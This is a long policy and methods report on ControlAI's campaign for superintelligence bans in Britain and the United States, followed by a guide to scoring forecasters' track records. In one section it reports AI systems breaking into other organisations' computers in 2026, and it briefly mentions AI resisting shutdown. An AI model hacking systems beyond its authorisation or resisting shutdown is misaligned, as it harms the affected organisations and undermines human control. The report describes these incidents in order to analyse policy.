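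The ban on automated AI research would affect leading companies immediately. *Call Me A Radical* (Phillips, 2026), a report on a Senate speech by Sanders, mentions Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to improve its successors. The promise implies that Anthropic already uses its models for such research. The draft would make it a crime to let AI choose the aims or methods of this research without human approval at each stage. This provision could slow the development of AI in general, although ControlAI presents its bill as narrow and says it leaves ordinary AI alone.

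Sanders and Casar changed their definition during September. Their early summary covered AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Opponents could have argued that existing chatbots already met this description. The definition in the later press release covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. It still doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or with the best expert in each field, and that choice could shift the start of the ban by several years.

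The American pause is much broader than the ban. The House bill defines advanced AI as any system trained with at least 10²⁵ computational operations, the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. The pause would bar companies from training, modifying or fine-tuning these systems, according to The Standard's summary. Unless the bill makes an exception, companies couldn't retrain a model to correct a safety problem. If Kuran and Sunstein are right about visible losses, voters will be less willing to accept the pause than the ban.

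### Tracing the campaign's influence

Process tracing starts with a list of the traces that ControlAI's campaign should have left if it contributed to these bills:

- Dated contact between ControlAI and the sponsors or their staff before they made their proposals.
- Wording or provisions in common that the sponsors are unlikely to have come up with on their own.
- Accounts in which the sponsors mention ControlAI, its statement or its briefings.
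- More support among politicians whom ControlAI had briefed than among similar politicians whom it had not.

These traces differ in how much they can show. Bayes' rule gives the reason:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | the campaign mattered) / P(evidence | it did not).

Evidence that would be likely whether or not the campaign had an effect barely changes the odds that it had one. Evidence that would be very surprising without the campaign makes an effect much more likely. If the campaign could not have had an effect without leaving a certain trace, and that trace is absent, then it had no effect.

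Contact with a sponsor's office is necessary for influencing a bill, but it is not strong evidence of influence. By May 2026, according to lgonza and the co-author, ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices. Congress has 535 voting members, so a randomly chosen office had about a 17% chance of having received a briefing. If ControlAI could influence a bill only after briefing the sponsor's office, learning that it had done so would multiply the odds that it influenced the bill by at most 1/0.17, or about six. The real figure would be lower, because ControlAI presumably approached offices that were already interested in AI. Mynet reports that ControlAI advised on the bill itself, which is stronger evidence.

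Shared wording is much stronger evidence of influence. Two people who defined superintelligence independently would be very unlikely to choose the same eleven words, so the definition in NC12 is close to proof that ControlAI influenced the amendment, even without ControlAI's own account of having worked on it. ControlAI published the text of the British bill under its own name, so its influence there doesn't have to be inferred from the wording.

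The American definition provides no comparable evidence. Its first part, about exceeding human cognitive performance, resembles FLI's statement, while its second, about disempowering humanity, is closer to ControlAI's concern with AI that overpowers governments. But both ideas were common long before either organisation asked legislators for a ban, so Sanders's staff could have found them in many places.

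The sponsors' accounts support the same conclusion. Sobel, writing for PoliticsHome, describes himself as part of a coalition of over 125 parliamentarians who support ControlAI's call for binding regulation. In their press release, Sanders and Casar cite warnings from scientists and the recent behaviour of AI systems, but don't mention ControlAI. Politicians don't always name the lobbyists who helped them, so this omission is only weak evidence that ControlAI had little influence. Sanders had also been in contact with at least one other alarmed advocate, Jeffrey Ladish.

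Nobody has published evidence on the last item in the list. ControlAI could have produced it by inviting a random half of MPs to a briefing first, then comparing how many in each half raised the subject in Parliament over the next few months. It would have needed to do this at the start, because MPs now hear about the campaign from each other.

### The break-ins of summer 2026

The most serious rival explanation for the bills is a series of incidents in which AI systems broke into other organisations' computers. After OpenAI disclosed the hacking of Hugging Face in July, Anthropic and Meta reported break-ins by their own models. If these incidents alone produced the bills, we should find little sign of the proposals before July, and sponsors should cite the incidents as their reason.

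The American bill fits this explanation well. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* reports that Sanders and Casar announced it on 3 September and that Sanders's office said the incidents had made it necessary. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that a bipartisan group of ten House members also cited the incidents when they urged their leaders to speed up work on AI bills.

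The British proposal predates the break-ins. In January a peer had asked for a domestic ban and an international agreement, and Sobel's amendment dates from March. The break-ins could still have affected the timing of the bill and the attention it received. Sobel ends his PoliticsHome article by warning that "this is an early warning shot; we may not get many more", which suggests that he had recent events in mind.

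There is little sign that the break-ins brought ControlAI new signatories. It had 125 in early May, and Sobel put the total at over 125 in an article supporting his bill. That figure could include a few additions, but a surge of alarm among parliamentarians should have produced more, unless ControlAI had stopped asking for signatures.

Kingdon's theory of policy windows suggests that ControlAI and the break-ins both mattered. Events in Britain fit the theory closely, because ControlAI had already circulated its main demands when the break-ins made the danger seem more concrete. Without ControlAI, some MP might well have called for action in September, but probably not with a 42-section bill that requires ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

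### The companies' calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei published his call for slower AI development, which other company leaders then endorsed. Sobel had already introduced his bill and Sanders had already announced his, so these statements can't have caused either proposal. They may have made the American bill easier to support when Sanders formally introduced it on 23 September. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) places the bill among calls from industry and government for a pause on the most advanced AI.

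Earlier statements from the companies probably mattered more. On 3 September, Sanders's office cited the companies' promises to pause if AI became too difficult to operate safely, and complained that the companies had not acted on them. ControlAI's British statement also relies on company leaders, listing them in its first sentence among those who have warned about extinction. The campaign could therefore support its case with the industry's own statements, without asking politicians to trust an unknown non-profit.

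Some employees of AI companies supported the American bill directly. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes endorsements from a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who said he was not speaking for his employer. These endorsements gave the bill credibility, but they don't show whether Sanders would have written it without the employees' support.

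The campaign wants a stricter policy than company leaders do. Phillips reports that in the week of Sanders's speech, Altman and Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes, which would require new safeguards before progress beyond each threshold. Their proposal would allow superintelligence under certain conditions, while the American bill would ban it permanently. Miotti argues that slowing down would do nothing to remove the threat of extinction.

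### Electoral calculation

Sanders was open about the electoral case for his bill. "Candidates have got to start talking about it now," he told Wu six weeks before the midterm elections (*Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*, 2026). The Los Angeles Times reports that several possible 2028 presidential candidates were also publishing AI proposals.

His behaviour after the election partly tests this explanation. If he had wanted only to help Democrats in the midterms, he would have had less reason to continue once they had won. On 2 December, he called AI a national emergency in a Senate speech and again demanded a pause and a ban. However, he also told senators that voters everywhere had responded well to candidates who opposed the advance of AI, so he may have been thinking about 2028, and ambition would lead him to say much the same things as sincere alarm.

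Electoral motives explain less in Britain, which doesn't have to hold a general election until 2029. Sobel belongs to the governing party and asked for something its leaders opposed, which was unlikely to help him get promoted. He may have gained publicity, but a backbencher could get that with far less effort than it takes to campaign for new criminal offences and an international treaty.

The evidence suggests that ControlAI deserves most of the credit for the British bill's content and some for its timing. In the United States, the break-ins and the election are enough to explain why Sanders acted, and ControlAI's reported advice may have affected only details.

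### From introduction to law

A single legislator can introduce a bill, but passing it requires a majority and usually the government's cooperation. A campaign can therefore be very good at getting bills introduced without changing the law. If ControlAI raised the chance that an MP would introduce a ban from 5% to 100%, and such a bill had a 1% chance of passing, the chance of a British ban would rise from 0.05% to 1%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why most of the remaining difficulty is in passing the bill.

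The British government refused to support Sobel's bill on the day he introduced it, saying that it was "exploring" narrower action on national security risks (Figueiredo, 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*). A week later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to change his mind, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). ControlAI's statement had at least 93 signatories at Westminster, so even if everyone who wrote to Burnham had signed it, up to a quarter of those signatories did not join them in asking for a ban.

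The bill's second reading, the first debate on its general principles, was scheduled for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* judged the bill unlikely to progress much further without government support. Private members' bills rarely become law, and MPs often introduce them to put pressure on ministers. If the government does propose narrower rules, ControlAI could reasonably claim some influence, although the summer's break-ins would also give ministers a reason to act.

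In the United States, the House bill went to the Committee on Oversight and Government Reform and the Senate bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Both will lapse if the current Congress does not pass them before it ends in early January 2027, and Sanders and Casar would then have to reintroduce them.

The new Congress will be more favourable to the campaign. Representative Yassamin Ansari, one of the bill's original supporters, wants the Democrats to put a pause and a ban at the top of their agenda from the first day. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice of candidate. But the question combined AI with data centres, and many of these voters may have been thinking about electricity bills.

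Democratic control of Congress would still not be enough to enact a ban. The party will have 56 senators, four short of the 60 usually needed to end debate on a bill. The administration opposes even mandatory licences for new models, so Trump would almost certainly veto a ban. Overriding his veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if every member voted. Democrats won at least 259 seats, and many of them have not endorsed the bill.

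Weaker measures have better prospects. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting a bill to require more reporting of safety incidents, along with disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a group to develop AI legislation. Sanders's demand for a ban may make a bill like Trahan's look moderate, although experiments on radical demands in other movements found no such effect.

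## How to score an advocate's track record

Getting a bill introduced shows that an advocate can persuade a legislator, not that the advocate is right. People often judge whether advocates are right by how their earlier predictions turned out. Because admirers remember the successes and critics remember the failures, judging fairly requires a fixed procedure. Even then, a good record of near-term predictions can be weak evidence for the advocate's central thesis.

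### Collecting and resolving predictions

An assessor can reduce the scope for favouritism by working in this order:

- Choose the sources in advance, such as every book, article and testimony by the advocate between two dates, and list every dated prediction in them.
- Settle what each prediction means before looking up what happened.
- Decide whether each event happened, using evidence chosen beforehand, such as official statistics.
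- Score the stated probabilities against the outcomes.
- Compare the score with a simple benchmark and with rivals' scores on the same events.

The second step leaves the most room for argument. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) uses a "clairvoyance test". A prediction passes if someone who could see the future should be able to tell whether it comes true without asking what it means. "The official American unemployment rate will exceed 10% in some month before 2030" passes. "AI will transform medicine by 2030" fails because people can disagree about what counts as a transformation.

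A prediction that an advocate repeats on forty podcasts should count once, or it will dominate the score. If the advocate's probability changes over time, the assessor can use the earliest one or the one the advocate held on a fixed date, as long as the same rule applies to rivals.

An advocate's record has to be compared with a benchmark because some events are easy to predict. Someone who says every year that no new country will test a nuclear weapon will usually be right without knowing anything about nuclear weapons. Tetlock and colleagues therefore compare forecasters with a rule that always predicts no change. An advocate who can't beat this rule may still be right about many things, but their record isn't evidence of special foresight.

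### The Brier score and calibration

The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − x)².

N is the number of predictions, f is the stated probability, and x is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1.

Suppose an advocate gives each of five events a probability of 95%, and two of them happen. Each success adds 0.05² = 0.0025 and each failure adds 0.95² = 0.9025, so the score is

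(2 × 0.0025 + 3 × 0.9025) / 5 ≈ 0.54.

Someone who claimed to know nothing and said 50% every time would score 0.25 whatever happened, and someone who said 40% every time would score 0.24. The confident advocate did much worse than both.

Tetlock and colleagues also split the score into a sum of two parts, calibration and refinement, and lower is better for both. Calibration is the squared gap between a stated probability and how often the events given that probability happened. Refinement is lower when a forecaster separates the events that happen from those that don't.

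| Probability given to each event | Calibration part | Refinement part | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | (0.95 − 0.40)² = 0.3025 | 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24 | 0.5425 |
| 50% | (0.50 − 0.40)² = 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 40% | (0.40 − 0.40)² = 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |

All three forecasters have the same refinement because each used a single probability for every event. The 40% forecaster is perfectly calibrated but had no idea which two events would happen. Nobody could have known in advance that 40% was the right figure.

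Even five predictions are enough to discredit extreme confidence. If each event had a 95% chance and the events were independent, three or more predictions would fail in about one of every 860 sets of five. If the advocate had said 60% and that was correct, a result this bad would occur about a third of the time. It therefore takes a much longer record to tell whether a cautious advocate's caution was justified.

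The Brier score barely distinguishes between forecasters who dismiss a disaster. If the disaster happens, someone who gave it a 1% chance scores 0.980, and someone who gave it 0.1% scores 0.998. A logarithmic score, which is −ln(f) when an event with forecast probability f happens, gives them 4.6 and 6.9, and gives an infinite penalty to anyone who said 0%. For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophic risks.

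### Selective quotation and vague claims

Choosing which predictions to quote can reverse the verdict on an advocate's record. An admirer who quotes only the two successes in the example gets a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0025, while a critic who quotes only the three failures gets 0.90, even though both quote real predictions accurately. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita argues in Cato Unbound's *Fox-Hedging or Knowing* (2011) that a proper assessment compares methods by their rates of success and failure, because there are always examples of failure.

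Many advocates say that something "will" happen without giving a probability. The assessor can try several numbers and see whether the verdict changes. If two of five such predictions came true, reading "will" as 70% gives a score of 0.33 and reading it as 95% gives 0.54. Any probability above 50% scores worse than the 0.25 benchmark, so the choice doesn't change the verdict here. Claims that something "could" happen fit any outcome. The assessor should leave them out of the score but report how many there are, because an advocate with three clear predictions and two hundred vague ones has little record to judge.

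A prediction without a date can come true but can never fail. If an assessor counts the successes and treats the rest as pending, the advocate will have a perfect record. The assessor should list undated predictions separately, including the ones that have come true. A long wait may also be weak evidence against them. A 1% annual risk of nuclear war, in an example from Tetlock and colleagues, would produce a war within ten years only about 10% of the time but within a century 63% of the time:

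1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

Conditional predictions are even harder to score. If an advocate says that regulation will ruin the AI industry, nobody can score the claim until a government regulates in roughly the way the advocate meant. In *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and Tetlock write that experts whose forecasts failed could always insist that the conditions had not been met. Advocates who state the condition precisely in advance have less room to do this.

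A long-range forecast can also be hard to score because the figures needed to check it may no longer be reliable, or may not exist, by the time it falls due. Open Philanthropy notes this problem in its study of old long-range forecasts.

Well-known commentators have little reason to make scoring easier. Gardner and Tetlock note that a famous pundit who does badly in a forecasting contest loses prestige, and that even one who does fairly well may lose some, because hardly anyone forecasts as well as their fans imagine. The economist Robin Hanson writes in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) that Tetlock had to promise his experts anonymity before they would take part.

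### Tetlock's study of experts

Tetlock's original study ran for almost twenty years. He collected 28,000 forecasts from 284 experts, according to the Long Now Foundation (2007). The experts included economists, political scientists and journalists. A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election, and the expert divided ten points among them.

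The results, published in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005, were poor. Collins, in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment*, reports that the experts barely beat a "chimp" that gave each outcome one chance in three, and did worse than simple rules that extended recent trends. Tetlock says in Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'* that events the experts were 90% sure of happened about 70% of the time. On those forecasts alone, the Brier score would be

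(0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.25,

the same as saying 50% every time.

Political ideology and qualifications did little to explain who forecast more accurately, but style of thinking mattered. In Cato Unbound's *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (2011), Gardner and Tetlock describe two groups, using names borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" apply one big idea to many subjects and often call outcomes certain or impossible. "Foxes" combine many sources and often say "maybe". Hedgehogs did worse than random guessing, and foxes did modestly better than it. Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes changed their minds by 59% of the amount that Bayes' rule required, and hedgehogs by 19%.

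The "hedgehog" label describes how someone reasons, so repeating one thesis in public doesn't by itself make a single-issue advocate a hedgehog. Advocates may do it because they think repetition works. ControlAI's decision to talk only about extinction is a communications strategy, so it doesn't show how its staff make forecasts. Tetlock's finding about hedgehogs also applies to both optimists and pessimists. He gives "boomster" and "doomster" hedgehogs as examples, so an investor who explains everything by the benefits of free markets deserves the same suspicion as someone who expects disaster everywhere.

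Fame is also a reason to doubt an advocate's forecasts. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that the confident pundits the media favour are, on average, worse forecasters than the cautious ones. He thinks producers choose a guest who confidently predicts a coup over one who says the status quo will probably continue. He gave no figure for the gap in that interview, so the interview doesn't justify discounting a particular celebrity's forecasts by a set amount. But his claim does suggest that the best-known AI advocates, both alarmed and sceptical, are more overconfident than people who share their views but rarely appear on television.

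Later critics think Tetlock made experts look worse than they are. In *Tackling Tetlock* (Bet On It), the economist Bryan Caplan objects that Tetlock left out questions experts would have considered too easy. His *My Defense of Experts Against the Leading Expert* (Bet On It) calls the questions "too hard for experts, and too easy for chimps". For example, a chimp choosing at random among three sensible options can't make an absurd prediction about economic growth. Undergraduates who answered the same kinds of questions did far worse than the experts. Caplan's objection limits Tetlock's result to disputed questions, but that still covers the dispute over AI.

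Another economist, John Cochrane, defends hedgehogs in Cato Unbound's *In Defense of the Hedgehogs* (2011). He thinks they are better at conditional forecasts, which estimate what a policy would do. His example is Milton Friedman, who argued in 1968 from a few simple principles that continued inflation would lead to stagnation and would not reduce unemployment. This defence matters for AI because the alarmed thesis is conditional on somebody building superintelligence. But Friedman is one success chosen in hindsight, and Gardner and Tetlock reply that there is virtually no evidence that experts predict conditions any better than outcomes.

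Collins reports that the hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes' and more accurate than 95% of individual hedgehogs, because extreme errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Averaging would help less with advocates from one camp, because their errors are probably in the same direction.

Tetlock has also corrected the popular idea that his study found expertise worthless. He and his colleagues analysed forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that they could not fully score until 2022. On the spread of nuclear weapons, specialists had an average Brier score of 0.034, compared with 0.057 for other forecasters (lower is better). Specialists also raised proportionally fewer false alarms. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of declaring itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others. But specialists did no better than other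 forecasters on changes to national borders. Only 15 specialists took part in the nuclear forecasts, and the researchers chose slow-moving subjects to give long-range forecasters a chance.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

People who bet against each other have to agree in advance on what the prediction means, when it will be judged and what evidence will settle it. The best-known example involved the biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had warned of disaster in *The Population Bomb*, and the economist Julian Simon, who expected human ingenuity to overcome shortages. Ehrlich chose five metals he thought would become scarcer: copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten. They bet on whether the inflation-adjusted price of $1,000 worth of these metals would rise or fall between 1980 and 1990, with the loser paying the difference. HumanProgress' *Luck or Insight* reports that Ehrlich lost and sent Simon a cheque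 for $576.07.

The bet showed that Ehrlich was wrong about those metals in that decade. He had chosen the metals and dates himself, so he could hardly blame them. But many commentators also treat the result as proof that natural resources aren't becoming scarce. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski object in *Luck or Skill?* (2009) that recessions, cartels, political upheaval and speculation also move prices. They replayed the bet over every ten-year period from 1900 to 2007. Marginal Revolution's *Revisiting Simon-Ehrlich* (2010) groups the results by starting decade. Pooley and Tupy leave out war years in *The Simon–Ehrlich bet re‐examined* (2020).

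| Analysis | Periods | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Kiel and colleagues | 98 ten-year periods, 1900 to 2007 | Ehrlich, 61.2% of the time |
| Kiel and colleagues | 83 periods of 25 years, 1900 to 2007 | Ehrlich, 59.0% of the time |
| Marginal Revolution | Ten-year periods starting in the 1980s | Simon, 8 of 10 |
| Marginal Revolution | Ten-year periods starting in the 1990s | Ehrlich, 6 of 10 |
| Pooley and Tupy | 1900 to 2019, excluding war years | Simon, 69.9% of the time |

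Kiel and colleagues conclude that Simon was lucky, but their evidence is weaker than 98 independent trials would be, because the periods overlap. A single boom in metal prices can decide ten of them, and the data cover fewer than eleven separate decades. A different measure favours Simon. Pooley and Tupy calculate that the five metals' time price, the working time needed to buy them, fell by 87.2% over 119 years.

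The starting date matters even over long periods. According to Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, copper cost more in real terms in 2024 than in 1980 but less than in 1900. Many small bets with different dates and measures would have been much better evidence about scarcity than one bet, but Ehrlich and Simon could not even agree on terms for a second bet.

### From a good record to the central thesis

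An advocate's record supports the central thesis only to the extent that the thesis made the successes more likely than its rivals did. Suppose that, if the thesis is true, some near-term event has a 60% chance of happening, and if its rival is true, the chance is 50%. If the event happens, the odds in favour of the thesis rise by a factor of 0.6/0.5 = 1.2. Ten independent successes out of ten multiply them by

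1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2.

So a spectacular record favours the thesis by only about 6 to 1. Someone who gave the thesis a 10% chance would raise that to about 41%, and someone who started at 1% would end at about 6%.

A perfect record would also be unusual even if the thesis were true, because about four of the ten predictions should fail. Each failure multiplies the odds by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, so six successes and four failures favour the thesis by only 1.2 to 1. Reaching 100 to 1 at this rate would take about 230 independent predictions. A single event that is 60% likely under the thesis and 1% likely under its rival would be much better evidence, because it would favour the thesis by 60 to 1 if it happened.

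Ten predictions about AI are also unlikely to be independent. An advocate who correctly expects faster progress may be right about a mathematics test, a programming test and a biology test for the same reason. If all ten successes have one cause, they count as one success and raise the odds by a factor of 1.2. Rivals who expected rapid progress but no catastrophe gain just as much. A sceptic's gain from pointing out that a company missed its deadlines is similarly limited, because slow progress is compatible with eventual disaster.

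A tournament that began in 2022 tested whether accurate forecasters agree about existential risk. Its 169 participants were specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions to resolve. Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of existential risk by 2100. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend.

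Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than specialists. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for specialists. The specialists were also more pessimistic about AI in the long run, so the AI questions alone slightly favor the more worried group. But results on four capability benchmarks are only indirect evidence about whether AI will kill people, and they aren't independent of one another. Many of the other questions concerned subjects such as hydrogen and carbon capture.

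Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

### When a catastrophe would leave no one to keep score

A prediction of human extinction can never be scored as correct, because nobody would be left to score it. A sceptic who gives extinction a 0% chance each year will therefore have a perfect Brier score whenever anyone calculates it. Survival counts against an advocate who predicted extinction by a date that has passed, but it does little to show whether 1% or zero is the better estimate of the annual risk.

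A single event can reverse a ranking of forecasters, as forecasts of nuclear war show. In 1997, specialists in Tetlock's study gave nuclear war a 5% chance within ten years, on average, and other participants gave it 13%. No war occurred, so the specialists had better average scores over the resolved periods, 0.01 compared with 0.06 (lower is better). Tetlock and colleagues calculate that if a war had broken out in the first ten years, the specialists would have scored worse than the others, 0.85 compared with 0.73. *The Probability Conflation* objects more broadly that forecasting contests don't fit the methods used to assess rare, extreme losses.

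Assessors can still score predictions of smaller harms, such as AI systems that resist shutdown in real use or AI-assisted attacks that kill some people. These predictions are most useful if the advocate explains in advance how each harm would make extinction more or less likely.

### Warnings that prevent their own fulfilment

A prediction can also fail because people acted on it. In the 1990s, programmers warned of the Y2K problem, in which computers that stored years as two digits would malfunction in 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few serious failures followed. Critics then called Y2K a false alarm. Some evidence supported them, since countries that had reportedly prepared much less, such as Italy, also avoided disaster. But those countries may have relied less on old software or benefited from repairs by foreign suppliers.

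The ozone layer is a clearer case. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer. Scientists reported a large hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed in 1987 to restrict the gases. Most of the expected damage never happened, and scientists can explain why because they can measure the gases in the atmosphere and calculate what continued production would have done.

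A warning of this kind means that harm will follow unless people act. If they act, the assessor should remove the prediction from the Brier score, provided the advocate stated the condition beforehand and the action was large enough to have prevented the harm. An advocate who predicted disaster unless superintelligence was banned can't claim this exception, because no country has passed a ban. The same rule should apply to sceptics. Someone who said in 1998 that Y2K would be harmless may have a good score because of repairs they considered a waste of money.

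### High stakes and weak evidence

A warning may deserve attention even if the person who gives it has a poor record. The philosopher Huw Price argues for this on the grounds that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it (Price 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

Price applies this to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He thinks people who want to set the risk aside carry a much heavier burden of proof than people who want others to consider it.

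The reasoning is a comparison of costs. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L that has probability p, it is worth taking when

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

If the disaster would cost 1,000 times as much as the precaution, the threshold probability for acting is 0.1%. Heeding such warnings would then be worthwhile on average even if 99 out of 100 were false. Hedgehogs in Tetlock's study similarly defended their false alarms by saying it was better to be safe than sorry. Collins reports that they still did worse than the foxes after Tetlock adjusted the scoring in their favour. The defence may therefore justify listening to an alarm, but it doesn't make the person who raised it a good forecaster.

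Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who feared that cold weather would damage its seals. NASA's managers said they aimed for no more than 1 catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per ten million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from a technology that could cause human extinction.

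Critics can object that this argument would justify taking too many warnings seriously. Anyone can describe a disaster large enough to make a tiny probability seem important, a problem philosophers call Pascal's mugging. If a society spent 0.1% of its income on each warning, a thousand warnings would use up all of it. Price accepts the objection in principle but answers that experts' estimates of the risk from AI are far from tiny, and that leading scientists are among those who worry. His answer depends on experts being able to estimate the probability of an unprecedented event, and track records have so far not shown that they can. Still, he needs only a small chance that the worried experts are right, and no sceptic has a track record that could rule that out.

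Whether the argument justifies a precaution depends on how expensive the precaution is. Gardner and Tetlock compare spending a few hundred million dollars to find and track most of the dangerous asteroids with spending a few trillion to build defences in orbit. Weak evidence could justify the search but not the defences. For AI, weak evidence could justify safety research and testing, but a worldwide halt would need better evidence, especially if the delay also led to deaths by holding back new medicines.

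## Track records of prominent AI advocates and sceptics

No published assessment of a prominent AI advocate follows the whole procedure described above. Most assessors chose which predictions to check, and several graded their own predictions. The alarmed advocates' clearest errors were about dates, while the sceptics' were about what language models could learn.

| Who and when | Claim | Stated confidence | Outcome by late 2026 | Own account since |
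|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology arrives by 2010 and people misuse it | A "guess" on the date, "virtual certainty" on misuse | Wrong | Disowns his work from before 2003 |
| Yudkowsky, 2001 | His institute's AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020 | "Probably around 2008 or 2010" | Wrong | Disowns his work from before 2003 |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | A small team has a key insight and its AI rapidly improves itself | No figure | Unresolved, but AI has developed differently so far | Claims to have done better than his opponent |
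| Hinton, 2016 | AI reads scans better than radiologists within five years | "Completely obvious", though perhaps ten years | Wrong about the effect on the profession | Admits speaking too broadly |
| LeCun, 2022 | No language model will learn from text that objects move with the table under them | Never | Wrong | Still considers language models a dead end |
| Marcus, 2022 | Deep learning may be near the limits of scaling | "May" and "perhaps" | Wrong about progress in general, right about persistent errors | Describes the claim as one about human-level AI |

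### Yudkowsky's early forecasts

Ben Garfinkel, who researches AI governance, collected examples of Yudkowsky's overconfidence in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* (2022). The oldest comes from an essay that Yudkowsky last revised in 1999. He guessed that nanotechnology, machines that build things atom by atom, would arrive "no later than 2010". He thought people would almost certainly misuse it, so he wanted superintelligence to arrive first.

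In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky predicted that his own small institute, which later became MIRI, would build an AI that surpassed humans "sometime between 2005 and 2020". The institute also planned a programming language called Flare, and promised in its documentation that Flare would solve problems "that cannot realistically be solved in any other language". Neither project led to such an AI, and nobody else had built one by 2020.

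Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote the nanotechnology essay, and his defenders think it unfair to hold it against him. Garfinkel accepts that this weakens the example but doesn't think twenty is very young. He also thinks the essay resembles Yudkowsky's current thesis, since in both cases Yudkowsky was far more certain than most people that a new technology would soon cause a disaster. According to Garfinkel, Yudkowsky's later writing about his early mistakes mostly explains why he was slow to see the danger of AI and doesn't discuss his habit of making overconfident forecasts.

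The third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, when Yudkowsky was in his late twenties, so youth can't excuse it. He imagined "a brain in a box in a basement", an AI that a small team would build after some deep new insight. It would then rewrite its own code and quickly become far more powerful. Hanson thought that progress depended more on computing power and accumulated knowledge. Today's leading AI companies rely on enormous amounts of both, and they have earned billions of dollars from AI without building a superintelligence. A sudden jump could still happen, so Yudkowsky's forecast hasn't strictly failed, but progress so far has looked more like what Hanson expected.

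Hanson also raised the idea of economic output growing by twenty orders of magnitude in a week. Yudkowsky answered that this "doesn't sound right" unless it meant the final stage, after the AI had acquired nanotechnology, and he expected some years of work before the AI reached a critical point. Garfinkel thinks Yudkowsky considered such growth at least plausible once the AI had nanotechnology, and argues that the forecast would be extreme even with half as many orders of magnitude and some delay.

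Hanson made mistakes too. He praised Cyc, a project to give computers common sense by entering facts by hand, which now looks like a dead end. Yudkowsky claims that events have supported his side of the debate more than Hanson's. Neither man gave probabilities, so their predictions can't be scored against each other.

Garfinkel's other examples are criticisms of Yudkowsky's arguments rather than failed predictions. One concerns a theorem in decision theory which shows that anyone whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising some quantity. Yudkowsky used it in 2016 to introduce the case that advanced AI would be dangerous. Critics reply that almost any behaviour maximises something, so the theorem is little help in predicting what an AI would do. Garfinkel finds this reply convincing but admits that the example counts only if the critics are right.

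He says he chose the examples because they were bad, expects that a complete review would make Yudkowsky's record look better, and gives a 50% chance that he will want to correct something in his post. Examples selected this way show that Yudkowsky has sometimes been badly overconfident, but not how often.

### Whether to defer to Yudkowsky

Garfinkel concludes that people should give Yudkowsky's estimate of the risk no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject for a long time. Yudkowsky doesn't ask for deference and has often warned against too much of it.

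An AI safety researcher objected in the comments on Garfinkel's post that people who do original work will have mixed records, and that those with cleaner records mostly never made a big claim. Yudkowsky saw early that human-level AI would matter enormously, when very few others did. The researcher added that effective altruists have moved a long way towards his views, and considered this stronger evidence than Garfinkel's examples. However, Yudkowsky persuaded many of those people himself, so their agreement partly reflects his influence.

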